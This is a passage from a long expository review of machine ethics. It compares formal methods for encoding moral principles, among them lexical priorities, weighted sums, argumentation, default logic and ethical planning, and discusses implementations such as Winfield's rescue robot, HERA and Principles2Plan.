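V(a, p) = the number of principles with priority p that action a violates

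The program compares how many violations each action has at the highest level, then works down until the counts differ. It chooses the action with fewer violations at that level, regardless of violations at lower levels. If the counts are the same at every level, the program reports a tie so that a person can decide or add another principle.

Drechsler and Plump's main example is an attacker who asks where someone is:

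| Principle | Priority | Tell the truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 | violated | satisfied |
| Truthfulness | 50 | satisfied | violated |

The counts differ at level 100, so the program selects the lie. This exception follows from the order, so nobody had to write "lying is allowed when it saves a life". The program still records the lie as a violation, much as Ross's broken promise still calls for an explanation.

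#### One life or a hundred

The life test does not count how many people are in danger. Suppose the truth would send the attacker to a hall with a hundred people, and the only possible lie would send the attacker to a house with one. Both answers endanger human life, so they tie at level 100. If they also tie on serious harm and autonomy, the program chooses the truthful answer, which sends the attacker to the hall.

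The simplest fix is to count people instead of violations. The program then chooses the lie, by 1 person to 100. But lower-ranked principles now matter only when the numbers are exactly equal. If the program counts expected deaths, any reduction in the risk of death, however small, justifies any number of lies and injuries.

A coarser repair keeps the comparison procedure and adds two principles, also at level 100, against endangering at least ten people and at least a hundred. Sending the attacker to the hall then violates three principles, while the lie violates one. But endangering ten people still ties with endangering ninety-nine, so truthfulness again decides between them.

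The designer could also tell the program to ignore small differences, such as those of fewer than ten people. This can produce a circle:

| Option | People endangered | Lies told |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The program ignores a difference of eight people and picks the option with fewer lies, so A beats B and B beats C. But A and C differ by sixteen people, which is too many to ignore, so C beats A. Every option loses to another, so the program has no best option.

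*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) mentions rules that stop applying once the harm prevented passes some threshold. Under such a rule, the program could lie whenever lying protected at least fifty more people. That gives the right answer here, but it requires the kind of written exception that Drechsler and Plump wanted to avoid, and someone has to justify setting the threshold at fifty rather than forty-nine.

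#### Hard rules

Drechsler and Plump also let designers make a principle *hard*. The program rejects an action that violates a hard principle whenever an alternative violates no hard principle. Their example is non-discrimination, which overrides protection of life because protection of life is not hard in their code. If a rescue robot could save everyone only by using a discriminatory criterion, it would have to let people die.

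Drechsler and Plump write that the framework reports cases where every action violates a hard principle, but the comparison procedure they print does not. When both actions being compared violate a hard principle, the procedure goes on to compare the ordinary levels and may select one of them. If every available action violates a hard principle, the program will therefore recommend a forbidden action without a warning unless another part of it checks for this case.

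### Weighted sums

A system can give each principle a numerical weight and pick the action with the best weighted sum. Dennis and Fisher describe robots that score each option by how close people are to danger, how close the robot is to danger and how close it is to its goal, then add up the weighted scores.

If each principle is simply violated or not, adding up penalties can give the same verdicts as ranking the principles in strict priority. For seven ranked principles, penalties of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 work because each is larger than all the lower ones combined. For example, violating the six lower principles together adds up to only 63. The two methods differ once a program measures the amount of harm, because enough small harms will then add up to more than a large one.

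*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* gives an example that counts against relying on sums. A hospital robot has enough power to resuscitate a patient but not to reach its charger afterwards. If other patients will probably need resuscitation later, the sum may favour letting this one die and recharging instead. The paper argues that nobody would trust a robot that did this. A maximiser could reply that lost trust belongs in the sum, but the robot would then need a good estimate of it.

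Like the act-utilitarian rule, a weighted sum permits either option in a tie and selects the least terrible option when all are terrible. A designer can forbid killing by giving it an infinite penalty, but if every option involves a killing, every total is minus infinity, and the program scores one death the same as ten.

### Weighted argumentation

In formal argumentation, a program represents reasons as arguments, some of which attack others, and looks for sets of arguments that can be accepted together. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a care robot whose patient refuses medication. The principles are assumptions that the program can give up. The weights are attached to the facts, with 7 for the risk of physical harm and 9 for the strength of the refusal.

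An argument is only as strong as its weakest fact. The argument for giving the medicine depends on the risk, so it has a strength of 7. The argument against depends on the refusal, so it has a strength of 9. The program finds two consistent solutions:

- act for the patient's benefit and give the medicine
- respect the patient's autonomy and don't give it.

The system can also keep both principles by ignoring their attacks on each other, at a cost of 7, if this is within the *inconsistency budget*, the largest cost the user has chosen to accept. This third solution supports both giving and withholding the medicine, so it does not settle the conflict. Baldi and colleagues conclude that 9 against 7 slightly favours withholding the medicine, but leave the choice to a human.

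The comparison assumes that a point of reluctance matters as much as a point of risk, so the principles have equal weight after all. The patient in the example also has reduced mental capacity, which raises the risk score but does not weaken the refusal. MedEthEx would treat such a refusal as less than fully autonomous and, given the likely harm, would favour trying again to persuade the patient.

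If the two arguments were equally strong, the program would list both solutions and recommend neither. If every option violates some principle, it can show which principle each solution gives up. Sometimes no stable solution exists, as when argument A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. Baldi and colleagues give these attacks strengths of 2, 1 and 4. Ignoring the weakest one leaves B and C standing, because C defeats A, which was the only argument against B. (They ignore the two weakest and list A and B as the result, but C still attacks A.)

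### Reasons as defaults

Default logic represents a moral reason as a rule that applies unless something defeats it. In the lunch example, the promise is a reason to go and the accident is a reason to stay and help. Written as an answer set program, the conflict is:

```
meet :- promised, not help.
help :- injured, not meet.
```

Given both facts, the program has two answer sets, one in which the person meets the friend and one in which they help. The programmer gives helping priority by deleting `not meet`, which leaves only the second answer set.

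A reason to act can be outweighed by a stronger reason or cancelled by a new fact. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch but come across an accident on the way. The reason to stay and help outweighs the promise, whereas the friend calling off the lunch would cancel it. A defeated reason can also apply again. If an ambulance arrives, you no longer have a reason to stay, so the promise applies again without anyone changing a weight or a priority.

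A tie produces several answer sets, which Horty distinguishes two ways of reading. On the first, the person ought to do something if at least one answer set requires it, so they ought to meet the friend and also ought to help. On the second, they ought to do something only if every answer set requires it, so they ought only to meet the friend or help.

When every option is forbidden, a program that treats prohibitions as defaults has several answer sets, each setting aside a different prohibition. If the programmer instead writes the prohibitions as strict constraints and requires some action, the program has no answer set, and that result alone does not show which prohibitions clashed.

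### Are there moral dilemmas with no right answer?

In a true moral dilemma, every option is wrong, unlike in a tie between acceptable options, where either will do. A standard example comes from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a concentration camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and threatens to kill both if she refuses.

Those who deny that such dilemmas exist often argue as follows:

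1. Suppose that she ought to save her son and ought to save her daughter.
2. If she ought to do each, she ought to do both.
3. If she ought to do both, she can do both.
4. She can't, so she did not have both obligations.

On this view, her real duty is to save one child or the other. Ross's theory fits this view well because it treats her duty to each child as only prima facie. Her anguish is natural, but it does not show that she acted wrongly.

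Defenders of dilemmas usually reject one of the steps. Bernard Williams denied that two separate obligations always combine into an obligation to do both. Defenders also argue that "save either one" misdescribes the case, because the child she leaves has a claim that nothing has outweighed. Ruth Barcan Marcus answered the charge that dilemmas make a moral code inconsistent. She argued that a code is consistent if people could follow all of it in some possible circumstances, even if bad luck sometimes prevents them. Her reply is good, and it also applies to programs, since a rule set can work for years before two of its rules clash.

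The dispute affects how to interpret an empty result. If true dilemmas don't exist, an empty result means that a rule, a fact or an option is missing, and the designers should add it. If they do exist, the empty result may be correct, and a program that always permits some action will sometimes permit a wrong one.

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* notes that a robot cannot always keep operating while performing only permissible actions unless its rules exclude dilemmas. It suggests requiring that principles of equal rank never clash completely, and also mentions permitting any option that at least one of the top-ranked principles permits. The second approach keeps the robot running, but in Sophie's case it would only relabel both choices as permissible.

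A more radical solution is to give machines only one duty. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed agent may eventually have only the duty to "satisfice" expected welfare, meaning to bring about enough of it. A machine with one duty can't face a conflict between duties, but if "enough" is a fixed amount, every option may still fall short.

Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. This limit is sensible for an adviser such as MedEthEx, which can leave the question to its user. Sileno and Zurek note that doing nothing is also a decision, so the limit is harder to apply to a car that is about to crash.

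A system that has to act needs to choose an option in every case, but it does not have to call that option permissible. When every option breaks a strict rule, it could report this, take the least bad option, and record which rule it broke. Someone who denies that moral dilemmas exist can treat the report as evidence of a fault to repair, while someone who accepts them can treat it as a reason to apologise or compensate the victims. Both still have to decide in advance what "least bad" means, because a list of strict prohibitions does not define it.

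## What must a catalogue of moral reasoning principles contain?

A designer who needs a definition of "least bad" could look for one in the several catalogues of moral principles that researchers have published. However, most entries contain too little detail for two programmers to write the same program from them.

### The existing catalogues

*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2024) arranges 21 principles in a tree, using 81 papers from three literature searches. Each entry defines a principle, describes how earlier researchers implemented it and lists its difficulties. The catalogue leaves out aims such as transparency and fairness, which many AI guidelines call principles, because they don't imply a verdict on any particular action.

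Three of the catalogue's 21 entries, deontology, virtue ethics and consequentialism, are families of theories and too broad to program. The benefit-cost rule has no entry, although the catalogue cites the paper in which Berreby and colleagues encode it. Woodgate and Ajmeri write that for consequentialists the best outcome is "the one in which benefits outweigh costs". This merges the threshold test, whether an option's benefits outweigh its costs, with the maximising test, whether it is the best option. Several options can pass the threshold test at once.

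The difficulties Woodgate and Ajmeri list for a principle don't always apply to the implementations they list. Under "do no harm", they cite Lindner and colleagues and warn that the principle gives no clear guidance when harm is inevitable. But Lindner and colleagues' formula always permits doing nothing, so the warning applies to a simpler version of the principle.

Zhong and colleagues give a broader table of sources of ethical guidance. It includes general principles, rules for one domain such as the laws of war and the Highway Code, virtues, and collections of moral judgements by experts or the public. It has separate rows for act utilitarianism and for weighing benefits against costs. But each row contains only a name and some example papers. The row for Kant's categorical imperative includes both Berreby and colleagues' paper and Lindner and Bentzen's. In the medical scenario, Berreby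 and colleagues' version forbids Beta, while Lindner and Bentzen's narrow reading permits it, so a robot's behaviour would depend on which paper its programmer used.

### Gensler's consistency requirements

The philosopher Harry Gensler collected principles of another kind in *Formal Ethics* (2002). He uses "formal" more narrowly than computer scientists do. He calls a principle formal if we can express it using only variables and abstract terms, such as "and", "believe", "desire" and "ought". "Follow your conscience" is formal, but "Don't steal" is not, because stealing is a concrete kind of act. A ban on killing is not formal either, even when written in code.

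Gensler models his formal ethical principles on logic, where we can reject a form of argument by finding an absurd instance of it. For example, "If I'm in Texas, I'm in the US; I'm in the US; so I'm in Texas" leads to a false conclusion for someone in Chicago. Gensler hopes that the ethical principles will be about as uncontroversial as logical ones. He counted 178 arguments in his logic textbook, most of them from actual philosophers, and found that only five depended on a disputed principle of logic. That is good evidence about logic, but it doesn't show that people will agree as much about ethics.

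The golden rule, "Treat others as you want to be treated", has absurd results if we take it literally. A host who loves peanuts would have to serve them to a guest with a peanut allergy. The version in *The Golden Rule* avoids this: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." The guest's situation includes the allergy, and the host would not consent to being served peanuts in that situation.

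This rule differs in kind from the benefit-cost rule, which takes an action and gives a verdict on it. A forum post by jorndoe (2022), *Gensler's Golden Rule*, presents Gensler's rule as a ban on combining two things: doing something to another person, and being unwilling to have it done to oneself in the same situation. Let D mean "I do this to you" and W mean "I am willing that someone do this to me in your situation". With O for "it ought to be that", the requirement is:

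O ¬(D ∧ ¬W)

The "ought" applies to the combination of doing something to another person and being unwilling to have it done to me. If I am unwilling, it doesn't follow that I ought not to do it, because I could change my attitude instead. Suppose a nurse is so afraid of needles that she would refuse a vaccination she badly needed. The rule requires her either to stop vaccinating patients or to become willing to be vaccinated herself. It doesn't forbid her to vaccinate a patient who needs it, and her fear may be what should change.

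The Catholic Register makes a similar point about hitting a younger sister. The rule doesn't ban hitting her outright, but allows it only if you can imagine being small and young like her and accepting the punch as just, so a consistent bully might satisfy it. In *GR Logic*, Gensler accepts that consistency reliably leads to right action only when combined with other things, such as knowledge and imagination.

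Universalisability, the requirement to evaluate similar cases similarly, applies to pairs of judgements. Hal, the diabetic who could take Carla's insulin, can put only his own life first and still satisfy universalisability by judging that Carla may take his insulin if their positions are reversed. To satisfy the golden rule as well, he must be willing for her to take it.

A catalogue should list consistency requirements separately from principles that sort actions. Like the formal properties of selection functions, these requirements restrict which judgements can go together but are compatible with many different principles. Applying them to a robot also requires deciding whose attitudes count, because a robot may have no wishes of its own.

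### What goes wrong without each field

Suppose a programmer wants a hospital robot to decide whether to wake patients for their medicine, and looks up the benefit-cost rule in a catalogue. The programmer needs an *informal statement* and its *source*, as well as a formula. For example, Berreby and colleagues' code disagrees with their prose, and a reader who sees only the code can't notice this.

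The entry must also specify the *object of the verdict*, which may be an act, a plan or a rule. Suppose waking a patient scores −1 and then giving them their medicine scores +4. If the robot judges each act by its own effects, the benefit-cost rule forbids waking the patient, so the patient never gets the medicine. If it judges the two acts as one plan, the total is +3 and the plan is permissible.

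Some principles need inputs that nobody has. In the 2022 draft of their taxonomy, Woodgate and Ajmeri observe that every principle in it needs a definition of welfare, and that some also need measures of luck, autonomy, contribution, utility or envy. In an envy-free division, for instance, nobody prefers another person's share. A program can't find such a division without data on how each person values every share.

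Without a *baseline*, the programmer can't tell whether preventing pain that would otherwise start during the night counts as a benefit.

*Dependence on alternatives* determines whether the robot can reuse stored verdicts when its options change. If the ward gets a drip that delivers medicine to sleeping patients and the other facts stay the same, a stored benefit-cost verdict remains correct because it doesn't depend on what else the robot could do. A stored act-utilitarian verdict may become wrong, because the drip could now be the best option.

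The programmer also has to know how the principle handles *ties and zero*, since software that expects one answer may take the first of two equally good options. An *empty result* can be worse, because if the robot stops whenever nothing is permissible, this has the same effect as withholding the medicine. The entry should also have an *uncertainty* field that specifies whether to use expected totals, worst cases or something else, since the robot can't be sure whether a patient will get back to sleep.

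The catalogue should record each principle's *properties* so that programmers know which later changes are safe, such as checking options in batches. It should also record the principle's *relations to other principles* so that programmers can avoid wasted work. For example, adding a ban on purely harmful actions to the benefit-cost rule changes nothing.

*Counterexamples* are the ethical equivalent of Gensler's absurd instances. But people disagree about which verdicts are absurd, as they do about the transplant case. An entry should therefore give the case and the verdict without labelling the principle "refuted".

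*Test cases* catch mistakes in the catalogue itself. The 2022 draft describes one egalitarian proposal as "maximizing" the disparity in how far people's preferences are satisfied, which is the opposite of equality. The 2024 version corrects this to "minimising". Testing the earlier wording on a choice between equal and unequal satisfaction for two people would have revealed the error.

### Two model entries

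The table shows these fields filled in for two rules. As before, A is the set of available options and g(a) is the total value of option a.

| Field | Benefit-cost rule | Act-utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal statement | An option is permissible if its good effects are at least as great as its bad ones. | An option is permissible if no available alternative has a better total outcome. |
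| Formula | f(A) = {a in A : g(a) ≥ 0} | f(A) = {a in A : g(a) ≥ g(b) for every b in A} |
| Source | Berreby and colleagues' code. Their prose requires a benefit above zero, as does Limarga and colleagues' "Hedonism". | Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Berreby and colleagues encode it for actions, and Limarga and colleagues for plans. |
| Object of the verdict | An action, or a plan with a single total | An action, or one of several plans that exclude one another |
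| Inputs | The option's effects, with a value for each | The same for every option, and a full list of options |
| Baseline | Essential. Doing nothing is usually the best choice. | Unnecessary, because changing it shifts every total equally |
| Dependence on alternatives | None | Adding or removing an option can change any verdict. |
| Ties and zero | Zero passes. Ties don't matter. | All options that tie for best pass. Zero has no special role. |
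| Empty result | Occurs if every option scores below zero. An option that scores zero prevents it. | Impossible with a finite list of at least one option |
| Uncertainty | The formula needs one total per option. Expected totals require probabilities. | The same. Horty's dominance rule needs no probabilities but often permits more. |
| Properties | Independence and all the choice properties except Consistency Preservation. The strict version adds Beneficence. | All seven choice properties, Maximal Welfare and Aggregationism, but not Independence |
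| Counterexamples | It permits walking past a drowning child, if the total covers only what the walker causes. | It requires a surgeon to kill a visitor for organs, and makes a tired nurse's free evening wrong. |
| Test cases | Totals −5, +5, +20: permits the last two. Total −5 alone: permits nothing. | Totals −5, +5, +20: permits the last. Total −5 alone: permits it. |
| Relations | Forbids everything that the ban on purely harmful actions forbids | The same as the rule that allows a shortfall of k from the best, with k = 0 |

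If some option scores zero, the benefit-cost rule permits everything that the act-utilitarian rule permits, because the best option then scores at least zero. This happens, for example, when the robot can do nothing and the baseline is doing nothing. A designer can also require an option to pass both rules. The combined test permits the best options if they do no net harm, and otherwise permits nothing.

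Good test cases distinguish a principle from its close relatives. Woodgate and Ajmeri repeat one that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used against maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Gamble A offers a 70% chance of gaining £100 and a 30% chance of losing £30. Gamble B offers an even chance of gaining or losing £10. If each pound counts as one point, the expected totals are 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30 = 61 for A and 0 for B.

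| Rule | Permits from A and B | Permits from B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost, as coded | A and B | B |
| Benefit-cost, strict version | A | nothing |
| Act-utilitarian | A | B |
| Maximin | B | B |

No two rules have the same row, so a programmer who ran both cases could tell which of the four a program contained.

### Could a catalogue be complete?

A catalogue can't list every possible principle. With only three options, there are 4,096 selection functions, because a function has 2 possible results for each of the three single options, 4 for each of the three pairs and 8 for the full set (2³ × 4³ × 8). With four options, there are more than four billion. Nobody would defend most of them, and a catalogue can combine many of the rest with parameters, as when a single entry for the rule that allows a shortfall of k covers infinitely many rules.

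Covering every principle that people actually hold is a more sensible aim, though still a distant one. Woodgate and Ajmeri leave out Confucian, Hindu, Islamic and other non-Western principles because these would need their own taxonomies. Including these traditions would add disagreements as well as entries. For example, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, that Confucian ethics rejects the doctrine of double effect.

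#### The particularist argument

Particularists doubt that even a complete catalogue of principles could capture good moral judgement. Donnan (2008), in a talk to the Oxford Philosophical Society, sets out definitions by Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism. *Atomism* is the view that a feature that is a reason in one case must be a reason in every other case, and in the same direction, while *holism* denies this.

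In the subway scene, for example, a simple utilitarian program counts the teenagers' amusement at harassing the elderly man as a benefit. A holist could reply that amusement is usually a reason in favour of an action, but that amusement at someone's distress is no reason at all, or even makes the harassment worse. The particularist argument then goes:

1. Whether a feature counts for or against an action depends on the other features of the situation.
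2. These features can combine in indefinitely many ways.
3. No list of principles can anticipate all the combinations that matter.
4. So good moral judgement can't consist of applying a list of principles.

Step 3 is the weak point because it doesn't follow from the first two. "Amusement counts in favour of an action unless it is amusement at someone's distress" is a general principle, yet it is compatible with holism. The particularist has to show that no finite list could cover every exception. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, offers some support from law. He writes that foreseeing every exception is as impossible as foreseeing every consequence, which is why legislators use vague phrases such as "reasonable cause" and leave courts to decide particular cases.

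In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity (2018) discusses a weaker view, on which some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Its defenders can't appeal to holism about all reasons, since they hold that some reasons are fixed. This view would suit a catalogue well, because an entry could record which inputs always count the same way. A programmer would then know that amusement needs a list of exceptions, while some other input might not.

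The more cautious version of particularism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* allows that some moral principles may exist, but holds that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need them. On this view, principles are "at best crutches", and can even lead us into error. This objection is weaker against giving principles to machines than against giving them to people, because a program without that sensitivity may need crutches. The warning about errors still applies.

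#### Practical wisdom

Virtue ethicists often make a related claim. In the 1970s, the philosopher John McDowell argued that if we tried to reduce a virtuous person's outlook to rules, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong, even to the people who wrote them. On this view, the virtuous person relies on practical wisdom, a trained ability to see what matters in a situation.

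This claim doesn't depend on holism. Suppose honesty and kindness always count in favour of an action. A doctor with bad news still has to judge how much to say today, in what words, and whether the patient's joke is an invitation to go on or a request to stop. The rule "be honest and kind" is correct but gives little help to anyone who can't already recognise kindness.

Bench-Capon separates good behaviour from good judgement. His agents only have to act as an ethical person would, while their designers hold the conception of virtue. This works when the designers can foresee the situation. His own example shows that a model can omit details that matter to a moral judgement. One diagram of states and actions represents both Aesop's fable, in which an ant refuses to feed a grasshopper who played all summer, and the parable in which a father feeds his idle son. Someone who approves of both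 responses has to justify them by a difference that isn't in the diagram, such as the son's remorse or the family tie.

#### Defaults, domains and learned exceptions

Default rules help with the complaint that exceptions make a rule impossibly long. In an answer set program, each exception can have its own line:

```
counts_for(Action, Person) :-
    amuses(Action, Person), not defeated(Action, Person).

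defeated(Action, Person) :- enjoys_distress(Action, Person).
```

When someone finds another exception, the programmer adds another line for `defeated` and leaves the general rule alone. Dancy also accepts that some features are reasons by default, which critics think makes his view hard to distinguish from generalism with exceptions. Defaults let the programmer record known exceptions, but until someone adds the missing line, the program treats an unforeseen case as a normal one.

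Restricting a principle to one domain reduces the number of unforeseen cases. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu recommend choosing an ethical theory and then a code for the domain, such as the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments. Their co-author Vivek Nallur works on robots that let relatives and carers see and hear an elderly person from a distance. A carer may need access to a patient in a bedroom, where the patient expects privacy. Medical experts and carers say that specific, measurable facts about the case determine which value should take priority. This is a small success for codification, and it depends on the robot staying in such situations.

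Nallur also wants machines to be able to break rules when all the principled options conflict with human instincts, as people sometimes do for someone else's benefit. The machine would then follow whichever principle the people immediately affected prefer. This approach handles some exceptions that no designer foresaw, but it is itself a general principle and has counterexamples. The people immediately affected may, for instance, prefer a principle that harms someone affected less directly.

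A system can also learn exceptions from examples. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe one that starts with hand-written ethical rules and learns the missing ones from cases and their verdicts. Its designers don't have to foresee every exception, but the examples must record the relevant features. A program can't learn that remorse matters if no case mentions it. Woodgate and Ajmeri add that such systems may learn the wrong rules or fail to extend them reliably to new cases.

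Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that machine learning alone is not enough, because ethical principles are explicit statements and applying one requires facts about the present situation that are absent from past data. The second reason isn't enough to support their conclusion, since a learned rule can apply to new facts. Explicit conditions can also be learned, as MedEthEx did from four medical cases. But people had already supplied the duties and scores, so MedEthEx doesn't refute the claim that learning alone is insufficient.

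A learned exception can also change a principle's properties. For example, the conditions that GenEth learned for a self-driving car don't produce a transitive ranking, so an entry that described the principle as transitive would have become false when the program added them. Each change to a principle therefore requires a new version of its entry, with the properties and test cases rechecked.

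## How is a set of moral rules built into a working system?

A formalised moral principle gives a programmer a test for sorting options. A working system also has to generate the options, predict the result of each, and carry out one that passes. The small wheeled robot described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) did all of this.

### From candidate actions to movement

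Suppose that a human is walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot is nearby. The robot makes its decision in five steps:

1. A tracking system supplies the position and heading of the robot and the human.
2. A simulator, which Winfield and colleagues call a *consequence engine*, tries out each of the robot's possible actions and predicts what will happen to both of them.
3. An evaluator scores the danger to each, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
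4. A rule selects the acceptable actions.
5. The robot's ordinary controller carries out one of them.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the actions that are least dangerous for the human. Here it selects "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole.

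This rule gives the human's safety strict priority, so it would sacrifice the robot to lower her danger from 10 to 9. It doesn't use the robot's safety to break ties. If shouting a warning also lowered her danger to 4 and put the robot in no danger, the rule would select both the shout and the collision.

In the tests, a second robot took the place of the human, and the hole was virtual and 60 cm square. Twice a second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible movements, looking ten seconds ahead. When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When another robot was heading for the hole, it left its route and deflected that robot every time. When two robots were heading for the hole, it saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs, and both in 9%.

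In one of the failed runs, the simulator favoured neither robot, and the rescuer tried to save both but failed to save either. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes led the simulator to detect danger to one robot first. The rescuer failed because it reconsidered every half-second and had nothing to make it stick to a choice. The tie itself was harmless, since saving either robot would have been better than saving neither.

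*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes the consequence engine as only ruling out actions. That fits the runs where the robot was alone, but in the rescues the scoring also drew it towards the robot in danger. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, calls the result "minimally ethical" and doesn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical. The programmers fixed the simulator's world model in advance, so the robot couldn't respond to changes in its surroundings.

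### One situation, several principles

The rescue robot had a single rule. HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", lets a robot judge the same situation by several principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, give the example of a care robot that wants the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. The robot could tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The programmer describes the lie as a chain of causes:

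lie → false belief (−1) → motivation → exercise → good health (+5)

Poor health has a value of −5. The programmer also states that the robot intends Mr Smith to be healthy, not to hold a false belief. HERA then checks the lie against the formula for each principle and reports which conditions the lie meets or violates. The table also covers the Bystander trolley case and a dilemma in which an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea.

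| Principle | Divert the trolley | Throw the person overboard | Lie to Mr Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | required | required | required |
| Pareto | optional | required | optional |
| Double effect | permissible | permissible | impermissible |

The Pareto principle forbids an option only if an alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in some respect. The doctrine of double effect forbids a lie if the false belief it causes, which is a bad effect, is the means to a good one. If the programmer instead gives the lie itself a value of −1, the doctrine still forbids it, but because the act is bad in itself.

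More surprisingly, in the boat case HERA doesn't count throwing the biggest person overboard as a cause of that person's death, because it uses the "but for" test of causation and the person would drown anyway if the boat sank. By the same reasoning, shooting that person wouldn't count as a cause of death if it also kept the boat afloat.

Lindner and colleagues also mark the doctrine as "not applicable" to refraining in their table of results, because refraining has no direct consequences in their models. This gap matters for a robot that has to act. If it followed the table literally, it would be forbidden to lie but would have no verdict on whether it may tell the truth.

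HERA ran on IMMANUEL, which Tolmeijer and colleagues describe as a robotic face and upper body. The robot stated verdicts aloud and named the condition that an action violated. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), participants and the robot discussed whether a lie was permissible. The robot expressed uncertainty, disagreed with the participant and asked for a justification. Participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgements were more certain at first than those who leaned towards deontological ones, but the difference disappeared by the end. The study tested how people respond to a robot that argues about ethics, and the robot never had to act on a verdict.

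HERA's main limitation is that people have to write the causal models by hand, although a robot can learn some of the values. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot doesn't know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, and it considers all four combinations equally likely. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, and it assumes such reactions are four times as likely when they are correct as when they are wrong. Under the utilitarian principle, its confidence that killing three people is permissible falls from 50% to 20%. A designer would still have to decide how confident the robot must be before it acts.

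### Moral rules as costs in a plan

A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Most planners accept problems in a standard language called PDDL. A programmer can build the moral rules into the problem, so that an ordinary planner finds an acceptable plan without a separate step to judge finished plans.

One way is to restrict which plans count as solutions. Krarup and colleagues do this for three principles:

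- For a ban on bad actions, they delete those actions from the problem.
- For "do no harm", they record each bad fact that an action produces and require that none of those facts is still true at the end.
- For utilitarianism, they ask the planner to reach the best conceivable final state, and then work down the list until it finds a plan.

The utilitarian search can take a long time, because 20 yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations. All three restrictions can also leave the planner with no solution.

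The other way is to penalise plans for moral faults. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) introduced "ethical rules", which express preferences among morally relevant features of plans, such as dishonesty. It showed how to convert these rules into soft goals, which a planner tries to meet but may give up. Later software converts them into action costs, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost.

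In an example from Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, a self-driving car could take an unauthorised shortcut. This may be justified if a passenger needs urgent medical help, but not on a leisure trip. Suppose that delaying urgent care costs 5 and breaking a traffic rule costs 2:

| Trip | Ordinary route | Shortcut | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical emergency | 5 | 2 | shortcut |
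| Leisure | 0 | 2 | ordinary route |

Nobody had to write a separate exception for emergencies. But penalties add up, so with these numbers, breaking three traffic rules would count as worse than delaying urgent care.

Costs also affect only the choice among plans that reach the goal. If the only way to the destination is through a crowd, the planner will return a plan that drives through it, however high the cost, as long as it is finite. For the planner to be able to reject that plan, the designer has to forbid driving through crowds or add "abandon the trip" as an acceptable ending with its own cost.

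### Language models as drafters

Writing ethical rules by hand takes a lot of work, and the rules differ from one situation to the next. Principles2Plan, a prototype from December 2025, gives the first draft to a large language model. The user works through four pages:

1. The user uploads the planning problem, describes the situation and names some broad principles, such as privacy or beneficence.
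2. The language model drafts rules and explains each one. The user adds, deletes and edits rules, and ranks the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5.
3. The language model translates the rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL, and the user checks the code. The system converts it into ordinary PDDL with action costs.
4. A standard planner called Fast Downward produces a plan with the ethical rules and another without them, and the user compares the two.

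The planner therefore chooses the actions without the language model. If the model drafts a bad rule, the user can find and delete it before it affects anything. This depends on the user understanding the code, and Zhong and colleagues concede that the experts they have in mind are unlikely to know PDDL.

*Machine Ethics*, a web page that summarises the underlying method, reports a test on nine scenarios in three domains. The drafted rules had an average similarity score of 0.82, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits". Zhong and colleagues call these results "not exceptional" but promising.

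The similarity score comes from Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. Sentences about the same subject tend to score highly even when they contradict each other. For example, "the robot may enter the bedroom at night" and "the robot may not enter the bedroom at night" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings. A high score therefore doesn't show that a rule is right, or even that it is consistent with the rule it resembles.

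The success rate for code doesn't show that the code means the same as the rule, and it was achieved with some human help. Neither this rate nor the similarity score measures whether the final plans were morally better or whether users notice bad rules. Zhong and colleagues report no user study of the prototype, and one would be more informative than a higher similarity score.

### A separate moral module

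In Principles2Plan, people settle the rules before the system acts. GRACE, an architecture that Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, applies rules while an AI agent is working and lets people correct them afterwards. Jahn and colleagues object that most AI agents combine their goals and their moral limits in one opaque decision process, so nobody can inspect or correct the moral part separately. GRACE divides the work among three modules:

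- The *Moral Module* uses formal logic to work out which types of action are permissible.
- The *Decision-Making Module* contains the original agent, which may be a language model, and chooses a specific action that serves its task.
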